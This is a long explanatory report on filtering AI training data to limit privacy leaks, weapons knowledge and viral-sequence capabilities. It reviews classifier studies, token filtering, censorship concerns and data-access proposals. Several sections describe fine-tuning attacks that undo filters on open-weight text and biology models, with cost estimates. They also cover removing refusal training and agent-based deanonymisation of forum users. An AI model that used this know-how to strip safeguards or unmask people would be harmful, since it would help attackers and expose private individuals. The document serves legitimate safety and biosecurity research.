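A cheaper option is to use differential privacy only when fine-tuning an ordinary model. A hospital could protect its patient notes this way, but anything the model had memorised in pretraining would remain. The model might also learn little from the notes. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on articles about recent AI systems, ordinary training raised its share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. With differentially private training at $\varepsilon = 8$, the share was 31.6%, so the model apparently learned almost nothing about the new subject.

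### Traits and identities that a model can infer

Someone posting under a false name might mention that they missed the last ferry home again and that their island's only baker has retired. No detector would flag either remark as personal data, but a model trained on some geography and local news might infer where the writer lives. It could do this even if the posts weren't in its training data, because someone could paste them into the prompt.

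In 2023, Robin Staab and others at ETH Zurich showed that language models can infer personal traits from what people write. They gave models the posts of real Reddit users and asked for traits such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and it worked much faster and more cheaply than people doing the same task. Removing obvious identifiers from the posts with an anonymisation tool didn't prevent the models from inferring these traits.

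Models can now work out people's names from their traits. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave an AI agent with internet access the profiles and conversations of people who had not used their names. The agent identified users of the forum Hacker News and participants in Anthropic's interview study with high precision, matching hours of work by a human investigator. Older methods needed structured data, such as lists of film ratings, but the agent could work from ordinary posts.

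Lermen and colleagues needed people whose identity they could confirm to check whether a match was right, so for one dataset they used Hacker News users whose profiles referred to their LinkedIn pages. These users had not tried very hard to hide, and more careful people may be harder to identify. Still, identifying someone used to take hours of skilled work, which protected people who weren't worth that effort. The researchers conclude that people can no longer rely on this protection.

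Cleaning the training data does little to stop a model from inferring private details from a text it is given. A developer would have to remove the knowledge that makes these inferences possible, such as which islands have ferries and how people in different regions write, and the model would lose much of its usefulness. Differential privacy doesn't help either, because the model needs only general knowledge and the text itself.

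## Filtering weapons-related text before training

Pattern rules can't recognise weapons-related knowledge, so a filter has to judge what a text is about. Developers use a classifier for this, a program that gives each document $x$ a score $s(x)$ between 0 and 1 for how hazardous it appears. They choose a threshold $\tau$ and remove every document with

$$s(x) \ge \tau.$$

A lower threshold catches more hazardous documents but also removes more harmless ones.

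Suppose a million documents include 1,000 hazardous ones, and the classifier catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It removes 950 hazardous documents and misses 50, but it also removes 9,990 harmless ones. As with the phone numbers, false alarms far outnumber correct detections. With a higher threshold, the classifier might catch 80% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flag only 0.1% of the rest. It would then remove only 999 harmless documents but miss 200 hazardous ones.

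Both kinds of error are more serious than they look from these numbers. A missed phone number exposes one person, but 50 missed documents about the same technique may be enough for a model to learn it. The harmless documents that a classifier removes, 1% of the collection, are mostly ones that resemble hazardous documents, such as papers on vaccines or food poisoning. A filter could therefore remove much of the collection's microbiology but very little on unrelated subjects.

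### Choosing a classifier

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe how Anthropic tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. They compared several classifiers:

- a small language model, fine-tuned on examples of harmful and harmless text
- the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from a written definition of harmful content
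- a pair of models, one of them specialised in harmful text, which flags a document if the specialised model finds it much easier to predict
- FastText, a simple and very fast program that looks at words and pairs of words
- a list of hazardous names, which flags documents that mention them often

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for testing the classifiers, so they had Claude write some. Claude produced the harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions, and a version without refusal training produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, the benchmark of weapons-related proxy questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet distinguished the two best, with an F1 score of 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94.

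Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over a whole pretraining set would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues scanned the data with a small model and, in one variant, added Sonnet as a second step. They then trained models from scratch on the filtered data. Surprisingly, the two-step filter slightly raised the models' scores on weapons-related questions instead of lowering them.

They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the documents Claude wrote, and that a written definition misses distinctions that a model can learn from labelled examples. The test was also rather easy, because all the documents were answers to exam questions, and the harmful and harmless ones answered different sets of questions. A high score on it is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will work on forum posts and scanned journals.

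Chen and colleagues settled on the small model alone. Its filter reduced the score on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. That is only 2.9 percentage points, but random guessing already scores 25%. Counting only the part above chance, the reduction is

$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = 1 - \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 33\%.$$

Scores on general knowledge, code, prose and natural science did not drop significantly. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers replaced the removed documents with others so that both models trained on the same number of examples.

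The experiment shows that a filter can remove some weapons-related knowledge without obvious damage elsewhere. It is a poor guide to how much a filter could remove from a strong model, because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing and had little knowledge to remove. The filtered model kept two thirds of that advantage. The 33% reduction is also the result for one threshold selected from several that the researchers tried, so it may be slightly overstated.

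### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering still protects a model after its weights are public. The researchers came mainly from EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several models from scratch, with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of training data each, and varied only the filtering.

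Their filter has two stages:

1. A program checks each document against a list of technical terms, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training data.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those whose content looks hazardous. The researchers had fine-tuned it on about 198,000 examples, some of them labelled by experts.

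The first stage takes very little computation and clears more than 90% of the documents. The second stage is meant to let through harmless documents that the first stage doesn't clear, such as a hospital leaflet on washing hands that happens to contain two of the terms. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

The "strong" filter in the study is the simpler one. It uses only the first stage, which removes every document with two listed terms. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final part with more scientific and high-quality text. The "weak" filter treats the main part the same way and uses the classifier only in the final part, where it removed 4.96%. A crude word list therefore accounted for most of the documents that each filter removed.

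O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP's biology questions, leaving out questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. In a harder version, the models didn't see the options side by side, and the researchers compared the probability each model assigned to each answer. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this version. On general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

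The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of biology papers that the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, typically fail within a few hundred steps (weight updates) of such training. The filtered models still had less of the removed knowledge than the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, an unlearning method tested for comparison.

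The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by adding documents with false biology to the training data. This mostly failed, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that text that merely sounds like biology helped the models guess the answers. To keep a model ignorant of a subject, leaving it out of the training data seems to work better than adding false information about it.

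### How much protection 10,000 steps give

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates in a footnote that an attack run of ten thousand steps costs about $50, based on close to ten hours on a single H200 chip at $5 an hour. The filtered models had not caught up with the unfiltered one by the end of the original runs, so full recovery may cost more.

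O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands, but argue that the real obstacle is the training material. Their attack used documents collected for the WMDP project, which cost more than $200,000 altogether, and they expect genuinely dangerous material to be harder to assemble. The $50 estimate also assumes that the attacker already has suitable data. This is a reasonable defence, but nobody has measured how good the data has to be for the attack to work, so it's unclear how large the obstacle is.

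EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* post defines a model as tamper-resistant if it still scores below the unfiltered model after the attack. EleutherAI doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good material.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the published models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They dispute that the filtered models' resistance to tampering comes from the missing information, because a change that takes little compute and leaves a model's answers the same could erase the filtered model's advantage. Their runs lasted only a few hundred steps, so they don't show what would happen over 10,000. But the results are a good reason not to treat slow relearning in one kind of attack as a guarantee against others.

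Filtering also seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that a filter can keep out a fact about a virus because it is precise and comes from few documents, whereas rudeness needs no special knowledge and a model can pick it up almost anywhere. This explanation fits both sets of results.

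### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A long article on farming may contain two sentences about a plant toxin. A document filter has to either keep those sentences or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. They point out that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from short phrases in English documents, so a model can learn from a few scattered sentences.

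They tested two versions. With masking, the model reads the flagged tokens but training doesn't reward it for predicting them. In the training formula, each token gets a weight $m$, which is 0 for flagged tokens and 1 for all others:

$$-\sum_i m_{i+1} \log p_\theta(t_{i+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_i)$$

Removal also replaces each flagged token with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees it. Masking leaves the surrounding text readable, but the model may still learn something from reading the flagged words. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in sentences.

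Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as biology. Their classifier reads the words on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" is medical in a text about influenza but not in one about computers. They labelled the classifier's training examples with a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into describable features, such as one for references to health.

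They measured the effect as a compute slowdown. Let $C$ be the computation used to train the filtered model. Let $C'$ be the computation with which an unfiltered model would predict medical text equally well. The slowdown is

$$\frac{C}{C'}.$$

With document filtering, the largest model knew as much about medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. With token removal, the fraction was less than one seven-thousandth. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

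The figure of 7,000 is approximate. Rathi and Radford's models span about two orders of magnitude in computation, while 7,000 is nearly four, so the figure seems to rely on extending a trend line well below the smallest model they trained. The exam results don't depend on that line, and they support the same conclusion. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering lowered their biology scores a little, but they showed no noticeable loss in other sciences or in non-science subjects.

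When asked common health questions, the token-filtered models sometimes repeated themselves and sometimes gave fluent but false answers, such as suggesting cancer as a cause of dry lips. A filter that removes too much could therefore leave a model confidently wrong about a subject the public often asks about.

Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the classifier's labels to test how much its mistakes matter. When the labels were fairly accurate, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold to remove far more text, and a large model can still learn most harmless subjects from what remains. But all the models got worse at harmless text as the filters removed more.

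### Refusing questions about a missing subject

Filtering a subject out of the training data might leave a model unable to recognise dangerous questions about it, and so unable to refuse them. Earlier work on toxic text partly supported this worry. Rathi and Radford tested it by training their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else.

The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model learned this distinction poorly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only has to detect unfamiliar words, which is much easier than judging whether a text is toxic.

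This wouldn't help a developer who wants different rules for different parts of the subject removed from the training data. For instance, the filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

### The cost to neighbouring sciences

Document filtering normally leaves the text it removes unused. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used some of it as negative examples. Once every 50 training steps, their method adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting the removed documents. They compared several methods in models with about a billion weights, with medicine again as the unwanted subject.

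The first three columns of figures show how much each method raised the model's loss on the correct answers to exam questions, compared with a model trained on everything. A higher loss means the model assigned the correct answers a lower probability. The last column shows how much fine-tuning on medical articles the model needed to predict such articles as well as the model trained on everything.

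| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 100,000 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2,090,000 |

Suppression made the knowledge about 20 times harder to restore than document filtering alone did, and it damaged biology less than token filtering did. Token filtering hurt biology about a third as much as medicine, roughly the same proportion as document filtering. Rathi and Radford had found that token filtering was clearly more precise than document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi's result doesn't refute that finding, because they tried only one filter strength for models of this size.

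The hundred thousand tokens in the last column, about the length of a novel, are far fewer than the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two papers used different measures. A model can probably get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their vocabulary and style, without learning enough to answer questions about them. The models in *DETER* were also much smaller. A claim that a filter is "hard to undo" is therefore difficult to interpret without knowing what counted as undoing it.

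The table also shows that filtering costs the model almost nothing in literature and law but removes knowledge that biologists would use. Chen and colleagues likewise found that performance in natural science was the first to drop when they filtered too aggressively. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little, and they regard improving the classifiers as an engineering problem. Better classifiers could keep harmless text such as hand-washing leaflets, but they wouldn't help with a paper that is useful to both a vaccine developer and an attacker, because flagging that paper isn't an error.

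### Answering from a text in the prompt

A model trained without data on a subject can still answer questions about it when given the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from summaries of biology papers. The closed-book version included only the question, while the open-book version added the summary that contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book version, much like the unfiltered one.

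Chatbots with a search tool routinely work under open-book conditions because they can look up what the filter removed. The filter therefore protects less against information that is easy to find online than against information that is obscure or absent from the web. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them fail the open-book questions as well. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then gave it the relevant text.

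O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model with a search tool adds little, because a person who can search the web could read the same page without it. They do not account for how models help people find and sort information, which may explain much of what beginners gained in the written trials.

However, the open-book test was easy by design. The researchers asked for questions that a non-expert could answer trivially with the summary at hand, so a model could pass by finding the right sentence. Planning a project from a dozen technical papers takes background knowledge that one summary doesn't supply. A filtered model may well be worse at it, but the study didn't test this. Rathi and Radford worry that larger models will need fewer examples to learn a missing subject from the prompt. They add that such a model would have to reason about the subject at length before answering, which gives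 a monitoring system more to detect.

For closed models, the weakness can be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep dual-use material in a restricted database and connect the model to it only for trusted users, such as a virologist with a verified account. Everyone else would use the filtered model without the database. Rathi and Radford similarly propose a filtered model for the public and a complete one for approved users. The company could build the complete model by adding the missing subject to the filtered one, so it wouldn't have to train a second model from scratch.

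Both proposals need somebody to decide who is trusted, and anyone with a stolen account could get around them. They also don't work for open-weight models, since anyone who has downloaded a model can connect it to any documents they like. Filtering matters most for open-weight models, so the restricted database only addresses the easier case of closed models.

### What developers say they filter

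Several leading companies mention filtering harmful content from their pretraining data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none of the statements they found in 2025 gave precise details of what the company removed, how much, how, or with what effect. Anthropic has published more than most, in a study by Chen and colleagues, but the study describes a filtering experiment and doesn't say whether any released Claude model uses the filter.

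Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI reused the weapons filters it had built for GPT-4o on gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in 2025. OpenAI also cut several biology datasets to about half their size.

Wallace and colleagues tested whether the smaller datasets had made a difference by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained without this reduction. They trained both models to stop refusing, then gave them biology tests. If the reduction had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse than o4-mini, but its biology scores were about what one would expect from its general ability.

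This result is weak evidence against filtering in general. If a fact appears in several papers, at least one of them will probably remain after the dataset is halved. The two models also differed in other ways. The result does suggest that moderate reductions achieve very little.

OpenAI didn't rely on the filter when it decided to release gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with a budget in the millions of dollars by training the model, with web browsing, to be as capable as possible at biology. The trained model mostly scored below OpenAI's closed o3 model, and only slightly above the best open-weight models then available. This kind of test is more informative to outsiders than a company's statement that it filtered its data, because it measures what an attacker could get out of the model.

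Newer disclosures aren't necessarily more complete. The *Beam Model Technical Report* of November 2026 says that the developers removed duplicates, sexual content and unnecessary personal data from the pretraining set. It doesn't list biological or chemical weapons among the categories removed, and it says that future filtering will include detection "for individual harms".

Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published list of removed documents would show attackers which documents to look for. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their filtered data for that reason. But a company could publish the share of documents removed and the scores before and after filtering without helping attackers, as *Deep Ignorance* did.

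### Filtering and censorship

A classifier that finds documents about pathogens can also be trained to find documents about a massacre. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that the methods for making AI models safe serve whoever decides what counts as harmful. Their argument covers refusal training and output filters as well as filtering pretraining data.

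Their main example is China. The country's rules require AI output to follow "socialist core values", and the Financial Times reported in 2024 that Chinese companies begin by filtering problematic information out of their training data and collecting sensitive keywords. The Communist Party's newspaper has created a dataset of approved text for training. Some Western models also give censored answers to prompts in simplified Chinese, though their makers never intended this, because so much of the available text in that script has already been censored.

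Ball and Hackemann describe filtering as the hardest of these methods to misuse, since it requires control of the whole training process and enough money to train a model. It is also the most thorough, because users can sometimes get a model to reveal a fact it was trained to withhold, but not one it never learned. Keyword lists can already remove text about particular events, and better classifiers make it easier to remove a whole viewpoint. Ball and Hackemann cite the study by Chen and colleagues on this point.

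Ball and Hackemann consider the reply that a government that wants to censor AI has other means, such as banning foreign models, so safety research may add little to its power. In democracies, courts and laws such as the EU's AI Act also limit what governments and companies can do, but Ball and Hackemann doubt that this protects people where such laws are missing or unenforced. They reject stopping research on these methods because models without safeguards have already harmed people and could help criminals. Instead, they ask for more openness about training, independent tests for suppressed information and a choice between competing models.

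The first reply is right about keyword lists, which censors used long before language models. It is less convincing for classifiers that recognise an idea in any wording, because these are new and safety researchers are helping to improve them. However, the limits of filtering also apply to censors, because anyone with an open-weight model and an uncensored account of an event can put the account in the prompt or fine-tune the model on it.

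A safety filter differs from a censor's filter mainly in which subjects it removes, and outsiders can't check those subjects unless the developer discloses them. A company that says only that it removed "harmful content" could mean instructions for making a nerve agent or criticism of a president. If developers published the categories they filter and the share of text removed under each, attackers would learn nothing useful, and censorship would be much harder to pass off as safety filtering.

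## Filtering the training data of protein and genome models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds, so it can be written as a string of letters. A genome is a much longer string with a four-letter alphabet. Protein and genome models learn from these strings much as a language model learns from text. The ESM-2 family of protein models learns to fill in hidden letters in proteins. Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, learns to predict the next letter of DNA. Its larger version has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters.

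Nobody tells these models what a sequence does. They can still learn something about it, because organisms with badly broken proteins rarely survive to appear in a database. To judge a mutation that replaces amino acid $a$ with $b$ at position $i$, a researcher hides that position and compares the probabilities the model gives to the two letters:

$$\log p(x_i = b \mid \text{rest}) - \log p(x_i = a \mid \text{rest})$$

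A very negative score means that evolution has rarely kept such a change, so the mutation is probably harmful. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues similarly used Evo 2's probabilities to assess variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. The models can also write new sequences. According to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, the institute's scientists designed working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, which might one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections. The New York Times (2026) reported this work and the worry that someone could use the technology to invent dangerous pathogens.

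Specialised biological models are usually much smaller than leading chatbots, and small research groups can train and adapt them. Maiwald and colleagues say that developers typically release these models with open weights. Brixi and colleagues, for example, published Evo 2's weights, code and data to promote open science. However, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that open weights were less common than open code, which about 58% of the models it surveyed provide. Only 1.4% of the notable biological models that aren't language models have any documented safeguard, compared with 95% of leading language models.

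### What ESM3-open and Evo 2 left out

The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed sequences unique to viruses from the training data. They also removed every sequence, viral or not, that belongs to anything on the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. They said they wanted to make the model perform worse on these sequences.

Evo 2's developers excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi). They kept bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. They excluded the genomes to ensure that the open model "did not disseminate the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses" (quoted in Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025, *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*). Brixi and colleagues found that Evo 2 predicted the excluded genomes poorly. Its scores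 also did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses.

Filtering biological sequences is much simpler than filtering text. A sequence database normally records which organism each entry comes from, so a developer can remove a group of viruses by name and doesn't need a classifier to identify them.

### Six tiers and five sizes

ESM3-open and Evo 2 each show what one filter did to one model. Maiwald and colleagues, a team that included the UK AI Security Institute, published a more systematic test in October 2026. They trained ESM-2 models from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on about 50 million protein sequences. They defined six nested tiers of viral proteins and used the four widest as filters:

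| Tier | What the filter removes | Share of sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 4.77% |
| 1 | All viral proteins | 0.88% |
| 2 | Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 0.26% |
| 3 | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 0.11% |

Tier 4 contains viruses on official lists of dangerous pathogens, and tier 5 contains influenza A. The researchers used both tiers only for testing. Tier 0 exists because some proteins in other organisms closely resemble viral ones, and a model could learn viral patterns from them.

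The researchers tested the models on three tasks. In language modelling, the model predicts hidden amino acids. In mutation effect prediction, it ranks mutations from harmless to damaging, and the researchers calculate how well this ranking correlates with laboratory measurements, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 a useless one. In contact prediction, the researchers use the model's internal activity to identify amino acids that are far apart along the chain but touch in the folded protein.

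The table shows what the tier 1 filter did to the first two tasks on viral proteins. A higher loss means worse predictions.

| Weights | Change in loss | Change in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | +0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | +0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | +0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | −0.124 |

A loss increase of 0.173 means the probability of the correct amino acid fell by about 16% on average, since $e^{-0.173} \approx 0.84$. The changes in correlation are statistically significant only in the two largest models. Contact prediction on viral proteins also got worse, by 2.8 percentage points in the largest model.

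On non-viral proteins, the filter changed the loss by no more than 0.008 at any model size and left mutation effect prediction almost unchanged. Contact prediction improved slightly in the largest models. The text filters were less selective, because they lowered performance on biology as well as on the removed subject.

Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models, mostly by preventing the gains that extra size would otherwise have brought. As the unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, their correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196, while that of the filtered models rose by only 0.071.

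### One family of viruses

The filter's effect varied widely between viral families, which the averages don't show. Among families with enough test sequences to count, Retroviridae, which includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the increase in the largest model's loss on viral proteins. It was also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that mutation effect prediction got worse. For the influenza family, the correlation fell by only 0.018.

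The unfiltered models performed best on Retroviridae, and filtering generally hurt performance most where the unfiltered model was strongest. It had less effect on the viruses that most worry biosecurity experts. In the model with 650 million weights, the loss rose by 0.361 on human-infecting viruses outside the official lists, but by only 0.070 on the listed pathogens and 0.008 on influenza A. This was partly because the model had learned little about those pathogens to begin with. ESM-2 is weaker on viral proteins than several other protein models, so filtering might have a larger effect on a better model.

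Each model in the study comes from a single training run, which makes small differences between model sizes uncertain. The runs were also shorter than those of the original ESM-2. Since the gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still growing when training stopped, the study may understate the effect of filtering.

### Undoing the filter for 80 dollars

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. They counted a model as recovered once it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. Models of every size recovered on average in both language modelling and mutation effect prediction, although they still scored somewhat below the unfiltered models on a few individual mutation tests. The fine-tuning used at most 1.3 billion tokens, about 0.4% of the 315 billion used in pretraining.

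The most expensive case was recovering language modelling in the largest model, which took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a common AI chip. The researchers price the chip at $4 an hour, for a total of $47 to $79. Smaller models cost less, and those with 8 and 35 million weights had already recovered at the first check. The researchers think the cost, which rises with model size, could become a real obstacle for much larger models. Recovery also made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but the loss was far smaller than the viral gap it closed.

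The filter lowered performance on viral proteins and almost nowhere else, but a little further training undid its effect. It therefore makes a difference for people who use the published model as it is, but adds only a small expense for anyone prepared to change the weights.

The $80 covers only computing time. It leaves out the work of finding and preparing suitable sequences, an omission Maiwald and colleagues consider reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant data is public. With text, by contrast, somebody has to collect scattered documents and judge which ones are useful. Viral sequences are easier to find because anyone can search for them using the same labels that make them easy for a developer to filter out.

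The price also applies only if somebody knows how to fine-tune a model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language models can help people remove such safeguards, and says data filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents may help users restore capabilities that a developer filtered out.

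None of these results measures danger directly. Maiwald and colleagues point out that no benchmark yet connects a change in loss or correlation with the ability to cause harm, and making a working virus takes much more than a prediction about a protein.

### Fine-tuning Evo 2

Black and colleagues had already tried to undo the effect of data filtering on a published model. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 human-infecting viruses and held out 12 others for testing. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy on bacteriophage genomes. They withheld the code and some details of the method because of the information hazard.

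The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of letters the model is choosing between. DNA has four letters, so pure guessing gives a perplexity of 4.

| Model | Viruses used for fine-tuning | Unseen viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Original Evo 2 | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Fine-tuned on bacteriophages | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned on human-infecting viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

The original model was barely better than guessing. Fine-tuning helped a lot on genomes in the fine-tuning data but only slightly on unseen ones, where the difference from the bacteriophage control was not statistically significant. Much of the gain may therefore be memorisation.

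The second test was to predict which mutations help the virus behind COVID-19 evade antibodies. None of the models had trained on this virus. Given one mutation that helps evasion and one that doesn't, the model fine-tuned on human-infecting viruses ranked them correctly 59% of the time, where chance is 50%. The other two models did no better than chance. EVEscape, an existing tool built for this purpose, scored 80%.

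Black and colleagues describe the result as a "rescue" of lost capabilities, but they had no copy of Evo 2 trained without the filter for comparison. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning can add some ability, but not how much the filter had taken away. If an unfiltered Evo 2 would also score about 60%, the fine-tuned model's 59% means that fine-tuning removed the filter's whole effect, but if it would score 80%, most of the protection survived. The researchers also had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could read from a million letters to about four thousand, which may have weakened all three versions. They didn't test whether the fine-tuned model could write viral genomes.

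*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) came closer to such a comparison by using ESM-2, which was trained on viral proteins, as a reference. Fine-tuning raised Evo 2's correlation with measured mutation effects in human viruses from 0.034 to 0.164, near ESM-2's level. But ESM-2 is a different kind of model, so its results show only roughly what an unfiltered Evo 2 could do. The fine-tuned model performed well on unseen species when its training data included close relatives, and much less well when the relatives were more distant.

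Wei and colleagues reached almost the same correlation, 0.159, without any fine-tuning, by fitting a simple formula to Evo 2's internal activity. They conclude that the knowledge was in the model despite the filter. I find this less convincing than the fine-tuning result, because the formula itself learned from several thousand measured mutations, and the same procedure on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that isn't built for genomes, reached a correlation about two thirds as high. Wei and colleagues add that the correlations are modest and that the model can't easily be exploited for harm.

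### Restricting the data

If anyone with the excluded data can undo a filter, one response is to control the data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Sequences and structures from viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed accounts, with logs and download limits |
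| 2 | Data on the traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval for each use |
| 4 | Data on variants that are more dangerous than the natural virus | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they run their programs on the data and take out only checked results. English health researchers already use such systems for patient records. An independent board would set binding rules for private companies and publicly funded laboratories. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with a co-author of the proposal, puts the share of restricted data at about 1%.

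Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed this framework. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the researchers endorsed the general idea of data controls, and the five levels are a later suggestion for how to design them.

Maiwald and colleagues found some support for the idea. When they removed only some virus families, the model with 650 million weights got worse mainly at those families, so it couldn't easily use data from other viruses to make up for what was missing. But fine-tuning the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap in predicting viral mutations on one benchmark and 33% on another. Restricting viral data would not prevent this partial recovery. The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers, since Maiwald co-wrote both the proposal and the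 study by Black and colleagues.

The bigger limitation is that the proposal covers only newly created data. The sequences that undid the filters in all three studies are already public, and no rule can recall existing copies. Bloomfield and colleagues hope mainly to control future measurements that link a virus's sequence to its behaviour, which are expensive to produce and, they assume, more useful to a model than sequences alone. They concede that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need to be revised if this approach generalises.

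NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes sorting models into tiers by risk and checking who may use the riskier ones, instead of filtering training data. This could also protect models trained on public data, but the weights of those models could no longer be open.

### Researchers' objections

Virologists need the data that these measures remove or restrict. *From single-sequences to evolutionary trajectories* (2026) used ESM-2 to study how mutations affect the virus that causes COVID-19, whose spike protein was in the model's training data. Black and colleagues acknowledge that weaker models of viruses could slow vaccine design, which matters most during an epidemic.

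*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this problem for the data levels. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This helps once everybody agrees there is an outbreak, but in the first weeks of a new disease somebody would still have to decide that the exemption applies. The ordinary rules would still cover research on related viruses before the outbreak.

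Scientists also have reason to distrust access committees. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and that researchers have complained of arbitrary decisions that are almost impossible to appeal. The deadlines and appeals they propose are meant to prevent these problems. Secure environments would also need enough computing power to train AI models, which would be expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues want public money to keep small laboratories from being shut out.

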